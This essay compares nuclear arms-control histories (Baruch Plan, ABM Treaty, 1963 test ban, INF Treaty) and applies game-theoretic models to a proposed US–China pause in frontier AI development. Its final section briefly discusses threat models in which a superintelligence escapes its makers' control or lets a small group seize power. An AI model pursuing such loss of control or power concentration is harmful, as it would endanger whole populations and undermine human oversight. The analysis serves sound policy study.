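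Each side proposed an order of steps that would have left the other at risk of withdrawing alone. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb programme and open its atomic industry while the United States still had bombs. If Washington had then found a reason to keep them, Moscow would have been left without a bomb and with fewer secrets. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could detect a secret Soviet programme. American conventional forces were shrinking fast, and OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, says that Washington saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe.

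On 31 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. Talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

Cables from Stalin's files help show how far fear and ambition each shaped Soviet policy. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes how the Soviet position on inspection changed. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were exploiting the fact that the Soviet proposals did not cover control, and suggested adding inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed. Holloway says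 this attention to detail does not show that either man considered an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its nuclear monopoly.

Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, but also that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. A leader who expected that would want a bomb whether he was frightened or ambitious. The timing is better evidence of ambition, because the Soviet programme began ten months before Baruch spoke and Moscow offered inspection in response to bad publicity. Delay also suited Moscow, since every year of talks brought the Soviet bomb closer.

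The American fear of disarming first was reasonable, but the order of steps the Americans proposed would also have kept their monopoly until the last stage. Even after that stage, American engineers would have known how to build another bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe found in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that support for such radical schemes could be broad but "tenuous and cynical". Fear probably explains more of the American position than of the Soviet one. Even a fairer order of steps might have failed, because Stalin seems to have wanted the bomb regardless of the terms offered.

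### Waiting for the Soviet economy to tire

By 1955 both sides had nuclear weapons, and some American officials thought time favored the United States. In a memo that June, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He argued that American military potential gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out, since Dulles knew the arms race was expensive but expected the other side to give in first.

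The Eisenhower administration said publicly that it could not enforce a disarmament agreement without inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. Fearon accepts that this problem helped prevent serious talks in the 1950s. But Dulles supported Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan for mutual observation flights mainly because it would divert public and allied pressure for arms control while the United States pursued an arms race it was doing well in.

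The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose work Fearon discusses, concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestricted race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with the Soviet Union. On that view, no deal could have satisfied both sides. Fearon thinks such a deal existed but Washington was waiting for a better one. Washington would have refused the same offers in either case, so one memo isn't enough to show which view is right. If Dulles was holding out, it was a poor bet, because the Soviet arsenal had largely caught up by the time the two sides signed SALT I in 1972.

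### Seeking an advantage through a treaty

Governments can also pursue superiority by negotiating. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) shows this for the ABM Treaty, signed together with SALT I. In a May 1969 memo, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, sought an agreement that would preserve equality "at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought that American electronics and computing would eventually produce missile defences far better than any the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed a system with a dozen sites. The Senate split 50–50 over the first phase that August, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard then supported a strict limit, because Congress was willing to fund only two sites and the limit would hold the Soviet Union to the same number. The United States proposed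 low limits in April 1970, and the Soviet Union accepted them in principle.

Laird and Packard regretted the offer that summer, when it seemed that Congress might pay for more sites after all. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. Later it wanted to place thousands of interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviet Union kept a single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equality, and the treaty allowed two sites each.

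Those who wanted an advantage won some concessions. The treaty permitted testing, left research on new kinds of defence open, and allowed either side to withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. A complete ban would have been easier to verify because it would also have outlawed tests, but Laird and Packard preferred to accept a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that American testing could continue. This is strong evidence that they cared more about a future lead than about verification.

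It is less clear that the president shared this aim. *Competitive arms control* (Maurer 2022) argues that American leaders used the talks to steer the nuclear competition towards areas of American strength. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on the American negotiator Paul Nitze, says that Nixon and Kissinger cared little about the details and wanted a deal before the 1972 election campaign. Both accounts can be partly right, since the demands for unequal numbers came from the Defense Department and the White House eventually dropped them. There is much less evidence about Soviet motives.

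The ABM Treaty also shows that the pursuit of advantage need not prevent agreement. Maurer points out that each side may gain something different. In the naval treaty of 1922, the United States got a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleship tonnage, while Japan got an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. The two sides may also expect different long-run results from the same terms. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) recommend that the United States consider more unequal trades like the one in 1922, including limits on its missile defences.

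### Upheaval at home

When a country's leaders change, so does its rival's estimate of what an agreement would be worth. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that political upheaval in one country makes agreements more likely, even when nobody knows whether the new leaders will be easier to deal with. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states.

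Suppose, for illustration, that a state gains 3 from a deal with strict inspections if its rival has little incentive to cheat, and loses 2 if the rival has a strong incentive. Without inspections, it gains 4 or loses 12. If the state sees only a 10 per cent chance that its rival is trustworthy, it will refuse both deals. If a new leader takes over and the estimate rises to 45 per cent, the inspected deal becomes worth trying (3 × 0.45 is more than 2 × 0.55), even though the state still thinks its rival is probably untrustworthy. The uninspected deal is still far too risky.

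Vaynman calls this path "risking". On the other path, "hedging", states that have restrained themselves informally become less sure of each other and sign a formal agreement with light monitoring as insurance.

Her argument is about doubt over compliance, but upheaval can also create doubt about how long a rival can hold out. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers studied Reagan's falling popularity and his party's election losses. A government that sees its rival weaken may try for a deal or wait for a better offer. In Fearon's second model, uncertainty about the other side's costs makes waiting worthwhile, so upheaval could prolong a standoff as well as end it.

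Leaders who want a deal also have to avoid seeming too eager for one. Weisiger (2024) notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow may fear that showing eagerness will invite demands for concessions on other issues. Russia made such a demand when it tried to tie New START to Western support for Ukraine.

### Superiority at the lowest cost

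Wanting superiority is not by itself a reason to keep racing, because a side that wants to be ahead should still prefer to get there at less expense. Suppose two rivals compete for something worth 100, and both expect a race to give A 70 and B 30 and to cost each of them 10. The race would leave A with 60 and B with 20. If they agreed to the same 70–30 split without racing, each would be better off by 10.

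This reply fails if the rivals disagree about who would win. Say the two sides are dividing 100, and racing would cost each of them 10. If A expects to get 70 from the race and B expects 60, A will accept no less than 60 and B no less than 50, which adds up to more than 100. If racing cost each side 20, they would accept 50 and 40, and a deal would be possible. Such disagreements should fade with experience, as Powell argued of doubts about a rival's strength, but a new technology can revive them, as missile defence did for Laird and Packard.

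The reply also fails when nobody can enforce the cheaper arrangement. The side behind would have to promise not to catch up, and the side ahead not to use its lead to demand more. In 1946, a deal that preserved the American atomic monopoly would have required Stalin to promise not to catch up. In such cases, the hope of coming out ahead blocks a deal only because of the commitment problem.

Finally, a side may want the race to be expensive. If Dulles expected the cost to wear the Soviet Union down, a cheaper race with the same balance of forces would have removed the pressure he was counting on. The Indian hardliners who valued Siachen for the losses it inflicted on Pakistan had a similar reason to refuse even a fair withdrawal.

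## How the explanations fare on the test ban and the INF Treaty

So far, each explanation has been tested mostly on cases that suit it. The longer negotiations that led to the nuclear test ban of 1963 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allow a stricter test, because the four explanations predict different things about them and many of the private papers are open, at least on the American side. In the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles.

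### What to look for in the test ban

From 1958 both superpowers said they wanted to stop testing nuclear weapons, but five years of talks ended in a treaty that allowed underground tests.

If the obstacle to agreement was that nobody could enforce a promise, a halt without inspections should have ended once one side stood to gain by testing, and officials should have worried most about secret tests. If the obstacle was secrecy, Soviet leaders should have said in private what they feared inspectors would see, and the two sides should have reached agreement wherever inspectors weren't needed. If the obstacle was that each side doubted the other, the talks should have progressed after reassuring gestures. If each side hoped to come out ahead, some officials should have opposed even a ban they could verify, and each government should have held out for the version that favoured it.

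### Three years without tests

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests and called on the United States and Britain to join. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year. All three countries then rushed through a last series of tests before talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts these events from declassified American documents. The moratorium that followed lasted almost three years, under two American presidents. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) says the talks during this period were troubled by uncertainty about verification, pressure at home to resume testing, and each side's wish to win over world opinion.

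Khrushchev openly ended the halt in nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, so detection played no part. The promise not to test was unenforced and had lasted as long as both sides preferred it. That fits the enforcement explanation, but it fits the explanation based on hope of advantage equally well. The Soviet military had been pressing Khrushchev to test, and the Pentagon had been pressing Eisenhower and then Kennedy.

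Breaking the halt first also gave Moscow a head start. Soviet scientists must have prepared their tests while the halt was still in force. Kennedy resumed underground testing within about two weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing until the following spring.

World opinion was one reason for Washington not to resume testing first. Eisenhower had complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Testing therefore damaged a country's reputation even without a treaty, but this did not stop Khrushchev.

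### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how well instruments could detect violations of a test ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But small earthquakes and underground explosions produce similar tremors, which distant instruments could not always tell apart, so inspectors might have to visit the site.

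American underground tests that autumn seemed to make the problem worse. The air force office that tracked foreign tests concluded that far more Soviet earthquakes would resemble explosions than the Geneva scientists had thought. The Soviet delegation correctly disputed the new figures. Burr and Montford explain that the air force had overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, but its work was so highly classified that nobody found the error for several years. By then the mistaken figures had strengthened the American case for more inspections. The harm here came from American secrecy about American data, not from the fear of inspectors that Coe and Vaynman describe.

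In June 1959 American officials discussed 100 inspections a year, which would have covered every suspicious event above five kilotons and about a twentieth of the smaller ones. By the early 1960s the usual American figure was 20, based on a rule of inspecting one in five unidentified events. Arthur Dean, the chief American delegate, described how he applied the rule in a letter to his superiors (Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). Soviet scientists claimed that their country had at most 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists counted more, so Washington would have wanted up to 20.

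The two sides' figures came closer over time but never met. Time's *world test ban chronology* dates the first Soviet offer to August 1960.

| | American request per year | Soviet offer per year |
|---|---|---|
| **August 1960** | 20 | 3 |
| **November 1961** | 12 to 20 | None |
| **November 1962** | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| **February 1963** | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| **July 1963** | Some, number no longer under discussion | None |

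A hypothetical example shows how much the quota mattered. If 60 unidentified events occurred in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose which events to visit at random, three inspections would give them a 23 per cent chance of reaching at least one test. Seven inspections would raise the chance to 47 per cent, and twelve to 69 per cent.

Seven inspections a year are better than three, but Washington had other ways to improve its chances of detecting a violation. Spies and satellites could point inspectors to the most suspicious events, and the statistician John Tukey was already working on how to choose which events to inspect. In 1959 the acting secretary of state, Christian Herter, told colleagues that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence", which does not require certain detection. A difference of four visits a year seems too small to have prevented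 a treaty that both sides badly wanted.

### A quarrel over what Dean had said

Part of the gap may have come from a misunderstanding. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, claimed that Dean had offered to accept three inspections. Dean said he had never gone below eight. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, backed Dean's account and said he had hoped Moscow would match the American cut.

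Norman Cousins, an American editor who visited Moscow in December 1962, brought back a Soviet version from an official named Zhukov. Zhukov said Khrushchev had been convinced that three inspections would satisfy Washington, partly because of something Kennedy's science adviser had said. Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. Dean and Zhukov both had reason to slant their accounts. If Zhukov was sincere, the episode deepened Soviet doubts about American good faith.

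A misunderstanding does not explain why the Soviet figure then stayed at three. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out. In April 1963 newspapers reported an unconfirmed Western offer of about 30 inspections over seven years, a little over four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*), but the Soviet Union did not raise its figure.

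### Why the treaty left out underground tests

Khrushchev gave one reason in his memoirs. He wrote that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". A top-secret paper prepared for the US disarmament agency in 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite, similarly judged that Moscow mainly feared that access to Soviet territory would help the United States find targets for an attack on Soviet forces.

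The Soviets had some grounds to suspect American motives. Eisenhower hoped that inspection would place "qualified observers" inside a closed society. Kennedy offered safeguards to keep inspectors from spying on their way to a site. When Averell Harriman repeated such assurances in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev compared them to a cat's promise to eat only mice and not the bacon, and he would not accept even one inspection.

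Harriman reports in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev, in the same conversation, also offered to admit Western inspectors to railway junctions, airfields and ports to guard against surprise attack. This is evidence against the secrecy explanation, because it suggests he can hardly have objected to all foreign inspectors. But these inspectors would have been posted in zones agreed by both sides, and he excluded missile bases, whereas a team investigating a tremor would have gone wherever it occurred. The offer is compatible with secrecy if the fear was of inspectors whose destination Moscow could not choose.

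A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water needed no inspectors. The two sides agreed on one within twelve days and signed it on 5 August 1963. The secrecy explanation therefore accounts well for what the treaty covered.

This explanation accounts less well for the date of the test ban. The United States had proposed versions of this limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. His exchange with Kennedy in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* shows that at one point he wanted to combine it with a five-year moratorium on underground tests, which would have given him most of a complete ban without inspections. He was holding out for a better version, as states do in Fearon's bargaining model.

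Relations had also improved. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both leaders wanted to reduce the danger of war, and Khrushchev praised a conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave in June 1963. This supports the view that mutual doubt had been the obstacle. But greater trust should have made Khrushchev more willing to admit inspectors, and he instead withdrew his offer of two or three visits. Harriman suspected another motive. In a report quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he wrote that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign so that China, which was about to test its own bomb, would be isolated.

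Some officials in Washington would have opposed any complete ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that only energetic testing "in all environments" could achieve or maintain American superiority. No number of inspections would have overcome that objection. Coe and Vaynman contend that domestic opposition obstructs arms control only because secrecy keeps governments from accepting the inspections their own hawks demand. The Chiefs are a counterexample, since they wanted to keep testing. They accepted the limited treaty on condition that underground testing continued.

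By 18 July the White House had moved from debating inspection to debating the article that would let a country withdraw from the treaty. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18* records that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, reasoned that the Soviets wanted a treaty and would accept American wording if Washington waited. The last arguments were about terms only because the negotiators had excluded from the treaty the tests that required inspection.

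The test ban held without a court or inspectors, even though underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders. The National Security Archive (2013) found that the American and Soviet governments tacitly agreed not to publicise these leaks. Both preferred keeping the treaty to quarrelling over small breaches, and neither had much to gain from a large breach because the treaty still allowed underground testing.

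### What to look for in the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit targets all over Europe. The United States answered with cruise missiles and the Pershing II, which could strike Soviet leaders with very little warning. The four explanations imply different accounts of how the INF Treaty came to remove these weapons.

| If the obstacle was | The treaty should have followed | Its collapse should have followed |
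|---|---|---|
| **Enforcement** | A way to see a breach and answer it in time | A breach that paid in spite of the answer |
| **Secrecy** | Inspections that revealed less | A loss of monitoring |
| **Mutual doubt** | Gestures that an aggressor would not have made | Growing suspicion of the other side's aims |
| **Hope of advantage** | One side giving up on better terms | A new military use for the missiles |

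### "Anytime, anywhere"

Satellites could count missile silos, but not missiles on lorries that moved at night. The United States therefore demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site "anytime, anywhere". Coe and Vaynman date this demand to the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, and argue that fear of exposure blocked agreement then. Their evidence for this date is thin, because the newspaper article they cite appeared in March 1987. The first round ended when the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived in Europe.

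The private record for 1987 contains much stronger evidence of a fear of exposure. As a treaty came within reach, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States and could study stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Critics in the government called the inspection demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether. The fear was probably real, since the CIA was responsible for catching Soviet cheating and still preferred no inspectors to reciprocal ones.

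Moscow meanwhile offered to accept more intrusive inspections than Washington wanted. The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, pointed out that the Americans now wanted inspectors only at the factory gates, while his government would let them inside. Coe and Vaynman think that some of the Soviet offers were bluffs. The offers still forced Washington to decide what inspections it would accept at home.

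### A scanner at the factory gate

The hardest technical problem was monitoring a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a longer-range missile the treaty allowed. The two had the same first stage and looked alike from the outside. Opening every canister would have exposed the design of a missile the Soviet Union meant to keep.

Sandia, the laboratory that later hosted the Siachen studies, built a full-scale test site for monitoring a factory's exits. An X-ray scanner at the gate measured a missile's second stage through the canister wall. Second stages differed in size between missile types, so the measurement showed which type was inside without revealing how it worked. Both sides understood that some cheating could still escape notice. The Soviets watched the scanner closely, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

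The scanner is the best example in this history of an instrument that made inspection more acceptable, but it solved the problem at only one factory. A change in the deal's scope had also made checking easier. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give up the missiles worldwide instead of keeping some in Asia, so any such missile seen after the deadline for destroying them would prove a violation. Coe and Vaynman's inference that a ban needs closer monitoring than a limit does not hold here, because a few hidden intermediate-range missiles would have mattered little to countries with thousands of other nuclear weapons.

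### What changed in Moscow

Soviet leaders had already begun to reconsider inspections in 1986, while discussing conventional forces. That August the head of the General Staff, Marshal Akhromeyev, told the Politburo that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. Oleg Grinevsky, an adviser to Gorbachev, replied that the Soviet Union would learn about American forces in return. The political members outvoted the marshal. Foreign Minister Shevardnadze later wrote that resistance to inspection had mostly been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

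Coe and Vaynman conclude that the Soviet leadership came to see the risks of inspection as mild, and that this made the treaty possible. But Akhromeyev's worry was much the same as the Admiralty's in 1932, and nobody claimed that his divisions had improved. The leaders had come to care less about exposure. They may have studied the risks and found them small, or wanted a treaty and told themselves that the risks were small. Gorbachev also had a domestic reason to welcome inspectors, who would help him supervise his own military industry.

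The order of events favours the second possibility, because it suggests that the Soviet Union held out for better terms and then gave up. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles. The Soviet Union refused. It had many SS-20s in place, while the United States had nothing comparable in Europe, and it hoped that protests in western Europe would stop the American deployment. When the protests failed, it left the talks. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev still made any deal on these missiles depend on limits to American missile defences. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and ten months later he signed a treaty close to Reagan's first proposal.

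Mutual doubt explains less of the timing. Gorbachev had stopped nuclear tests and admitted American seismologists before the INF Treaty, but his large cuts in conventional forces came a year after it. The treaty required extensive verification, and the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, so an American government could accept it without much trust.

The last disputes over the INF Treaty were about verification. Less than a month before the signing, when the two sides had settled which missiles to destroy, senior officials met to decide which sites inspectors could enter. The United States was still trying to exclude some American sites. This supports the secrecy explanation only moderately, because negotiators have to know what a treaty bans before they can work out where to send inspectors.

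### Destruction, then collapse

By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and made short-notice visits to former bases. Each side also kept monitors at one of the other's factories, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. The inspections ended in 2001, as the INF Treaty provided.

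In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty by testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile could not reach 500 kilometres, the treaty's lower limit, and accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. In 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said he thought Russia had hidden the breach by testing the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some weapons, and then at short range from a mobile one. By his account, the two kinds of test together allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile that month.

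If the American account is right, Russia kept its missile and lost only the treaty's limit on American missiles. Iklé would have called the American response restorative and expected it to deter little. The loss of inspections probably mattered less. Monitors at Votkinsk would likely have missed the 9M729, because a different organisation developed it, and American intelligence found it without them.

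Both governments also had reasons to want such missiles again. Russian leaders had complained since the 2000s that the treaty bound only two countries while Russia's neighbours armed freely. American officials said in 2018 that China's missiles were one reason to leave. If Washington wanted to leave anyway, its withdrawal was hardly a punishment. China had also figured in Harriman's theory about the test ban. The models behind the four explanations have only two players, so they cannot capture a deal that one rival signs or abandons because of a third country.

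### Records that could decide between them

Secrecy and the hope of advantage explain Khrushchev's refusal of a fourth inspection under the test ban about equally well. The Soviet leadership's papers from the winter of 1962–63 might show which explanation is better. A military study listing sites that inspectors could have reached would favour secrecy, especially if it showed why three visits were tolerable and five were not. An instruction to stay at three until Washington gave in would favour the hope of advantage. Evidence that Soviet leaders were surprised by Kennedy's refusal would support Zhukov's story, including the role it gives to mutual doubt.

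During the second round of talks on the INF Treaty, several Soviet agencies concluded that earlier fears of inspection were exaggerated. The dates of their studies matter most in explaining the treaty. If the agencies assessed particular factories and reached their conclusion before Gorbachev decided he wanted a treaty, secrecy was probably a real barrier that careful design removed. If he asked for the studies after deciding, they served to justify a choice he had already made.

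Russian files on the 9M729 would be equally useful. They might show whether the officials who approved the missile expected the Americans to find it, and what response they expected. Better monitoring might have deterred the officials if they were counting on secrecy, but if they expected discovery, the treaty failed because they did not fear the consequences.

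## Whether an AI race sets its rivals the same choice

A pause in training the most capable AI models would be a mutual withdrawal, mainly between the United States and China and between their AI companies. The test ban and the INF Treaty dealt with weapons whose value each side roughly understood. AI may differ in two ways. A lead might be worth more than any lead in missiles, which would discourage a pause, and a badly controlled system might ruin both countries, whichever built it, which would encourage one. People who take both possibilities seriously still disagree about which game in game theory describes the rivals' choice.

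The disagreement is mostly about *superintelligence*, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody knows whether or when it will exist, so every estimate of what a lead would be worth, or how dangerous a race would be, is partly a guess.

### If the winner takes control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote two statements as signs that many Americans believe a race is already under way. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised the American government to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that does most mental work at least as well as people do. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

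People who hold this view see the AI race as an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a very large prize. They argue that the United States gains by continuing if China stops, and would lose too much by stopping if China continues. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued along these lines in 2025, after a public call to prohibit superintelligence. It pointed out that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had just announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites this argument as a typical objection to a moratorium.

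The objection depends on a lead being decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for a decisive lead. Military capability would have to jump too fast for rivals to follow, because with gradual progress they would build their own systems and stay roughly level. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a country that had lost the race could still threaten to retaliate.

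As Rendall and colleagues report, some analysts fear that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or create an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such systems even if a superintelligence designed them. Others expect spies to eliminate any lead. If the doubters are right, winning the race is worth much less than the argument for racing assumes.

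### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. They argue that racing is self-defeating under these assumptions, for three reasons.

1. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the work is finished. Secrecy is a poor protection, because the project would be too big to hide. If spies can get in, the rival may simply steal the results and keep up.
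2. A system able to overwhelm every army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. A decisive lead also requires a sudden jump in capability, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control. Competition would meanwhile draw resources away from that work.
3. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their own government. An American victory might therefore end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

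Katzke and Futerman call the AI race a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game, because each government would rather hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

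The illustration answers the question only if mutual restraint is worth that much more than racing alone. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They think any non-negligible chance of disaster is enough to make restraint the better choice, because they assume that governments want only security. Racing against a rival that has stopped would then bring danger and no benefit. A government that also wants to dominate might accept a small risk of disaster to do so.

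Even a purely defensive government may race if it doubts that its rival will hold back. In one hypothetical example, the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It therefore builds, accepting a 10 per cent chance of extinction to avoid a 20 per cent chance of Chinese dominance.

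### No parity to settle on

The superpowers' agreements on strategic arms rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability. Neither side could expect to disarm the other, so both could accept equal limits. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that an AI race may offer no balance that both sides could accept if the winner could keep a lasting monopoly. The government that was behind would welcome monitoring that warned it of its rival's progress, but the leader would have no reason to accept such monitoring, since the warning would reduce the value of its lead.

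Daley does not claim that this is the current situation. He thinks limited monitoring is plausible as long as neither government can be sure that a temporary lead will last. But if the leader is confident enough to prefer a race to a mutual pause (R above C), there is no bargain for inspectors to verify or for anyone to enforce.

In the nearest precedent, in 1946, the leader proposed a deal, but the Soviet Union, the laggard, preferred to catch up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that might suit both sides better, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This rewards the laggard for staying behind, but it helps only if the leader thinks the laggard's restraint is worth sharing those discoveries for.

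### The three views in one set of payoffs

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has written down payoffs in which these views differ only in the numbers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, lets *Y* be what a government gains from surviving, whoever is in control, and *Z* the additional value of having strategic control. In a contested race it expects a share χ of that control, and a mutual pause preserves the share. Developing AI costs *c* and pausing costs *d*. Catastrophe destroys both *Y* and *Z*, and its probability is *p*₀ if neither side advances, *p*₁ if one does and *p*₂ if both do. The four payoffs are then

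C = (1 − *p*₀)(*Y* + χ*Z*) − *d*

T = (1 − *p*₁)(*Y* + *Z*) − *c*

R = (1 − *p*₂)(*Y* + χ*Z*) − *c*

S = (1 − *p*₁)*Y* − *d*

In Gan's example, *Y* is 1, *Z* is 4, each side's share is a half, and the costs are 0.8 for developing and 0.2 for pausing. The risks are 10, 20 and 40 per cent. These values give C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of *Y* and *Z*.

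If his other inputs stay the same and the risk of catastrophe is *q* whether one side races or both do, then T = 4.2 − 5*q*, R = 2.2 − 3*q* and S = 0.8 − *q*, while C stays at 2.5.

| Risk if anyone races | Both pause (C) | Race alone (T) | Both race (R) | Pause alone (S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **50%** | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Assurance game |
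| **80%** | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Pausing pays whatever the rival does |

The game changes at 34 per cent, where T falls below C, and again at 70 per cent, where R falls below S. Both thresholds are calculated from assumed inputs and are not estimates of real-world values.

When the risk is below 34 per cent, a government would race even if its rival paused, because having all of the control instead of half is worth the extra danger. Above 34 per cent, it would rather pause if its rival does, and the higher the risk, the less sure it must be that the rival will pause. It must be two-thirds sure at a risk of 40 per cent, but only one-third sure at 50 per cent.

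Above the upper threshold, a country in this version stops even if its rival continues, because a share of control that it will probably not live to enjoy no longer justifies the cost of development. For the same reason, it would not resume if it caught its rival breaking a pause, so it could not deter a breach by threatening to resume. Stopping alone does not make the country safer, because its rival's race carries the same risk.

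The first threshold also depends on what a government values. If survival were worth 10 instead of 1, the prisoner's dilemma would end at a risk of about 19 per cent. If control mattered so much that survival and costs hardly counted, it would end at 55 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent can therefore conclude, without faulty reasoning, either that the race is a prisoner's dilemma or that it is not.

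Daley's worry arises when the shares are unequal. Suppose the leader expects nine-tenths of the control if both race, but a pause would make the two sides equal. A mutual race is then worth 3.8 − 4.6*q* to the leader and the pause is worth 2.5, so the leader will refuse to sign if *q* is below about 28 per cent. Terms that are more attractive to the leader give the laggard more reason to break them. If the pause preserves the leader's nine-tenths, the leader will sign, but the laggard gets only 1.06 from complying and does better by racing alone until the risk reaches about 63 per cent.

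A fourth game can arise if two racers are much more dangerous than one, for example because each cuts corners to beat the other. With risks of 20 per cent for one racer and 60 per cent for two, the payoffs are T = 3.2, C = 2.5, S = 0.6 and R = 0.4. Each side would most like to race alone, but would rather give way than have both race. Game theorists call this *chicken*. A government gains by convincing its rival that it will never stop, which hinders talks about stopping.

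### What each government believes

A government can act only on its own estimate of the danger. If the true risk were 60 per cent and both governments thought it was 20, both would race as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Gan describes the risks in his game as the stakes that governments perceive. These risks are much lower than in the scenario behind his simulations, where a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time.

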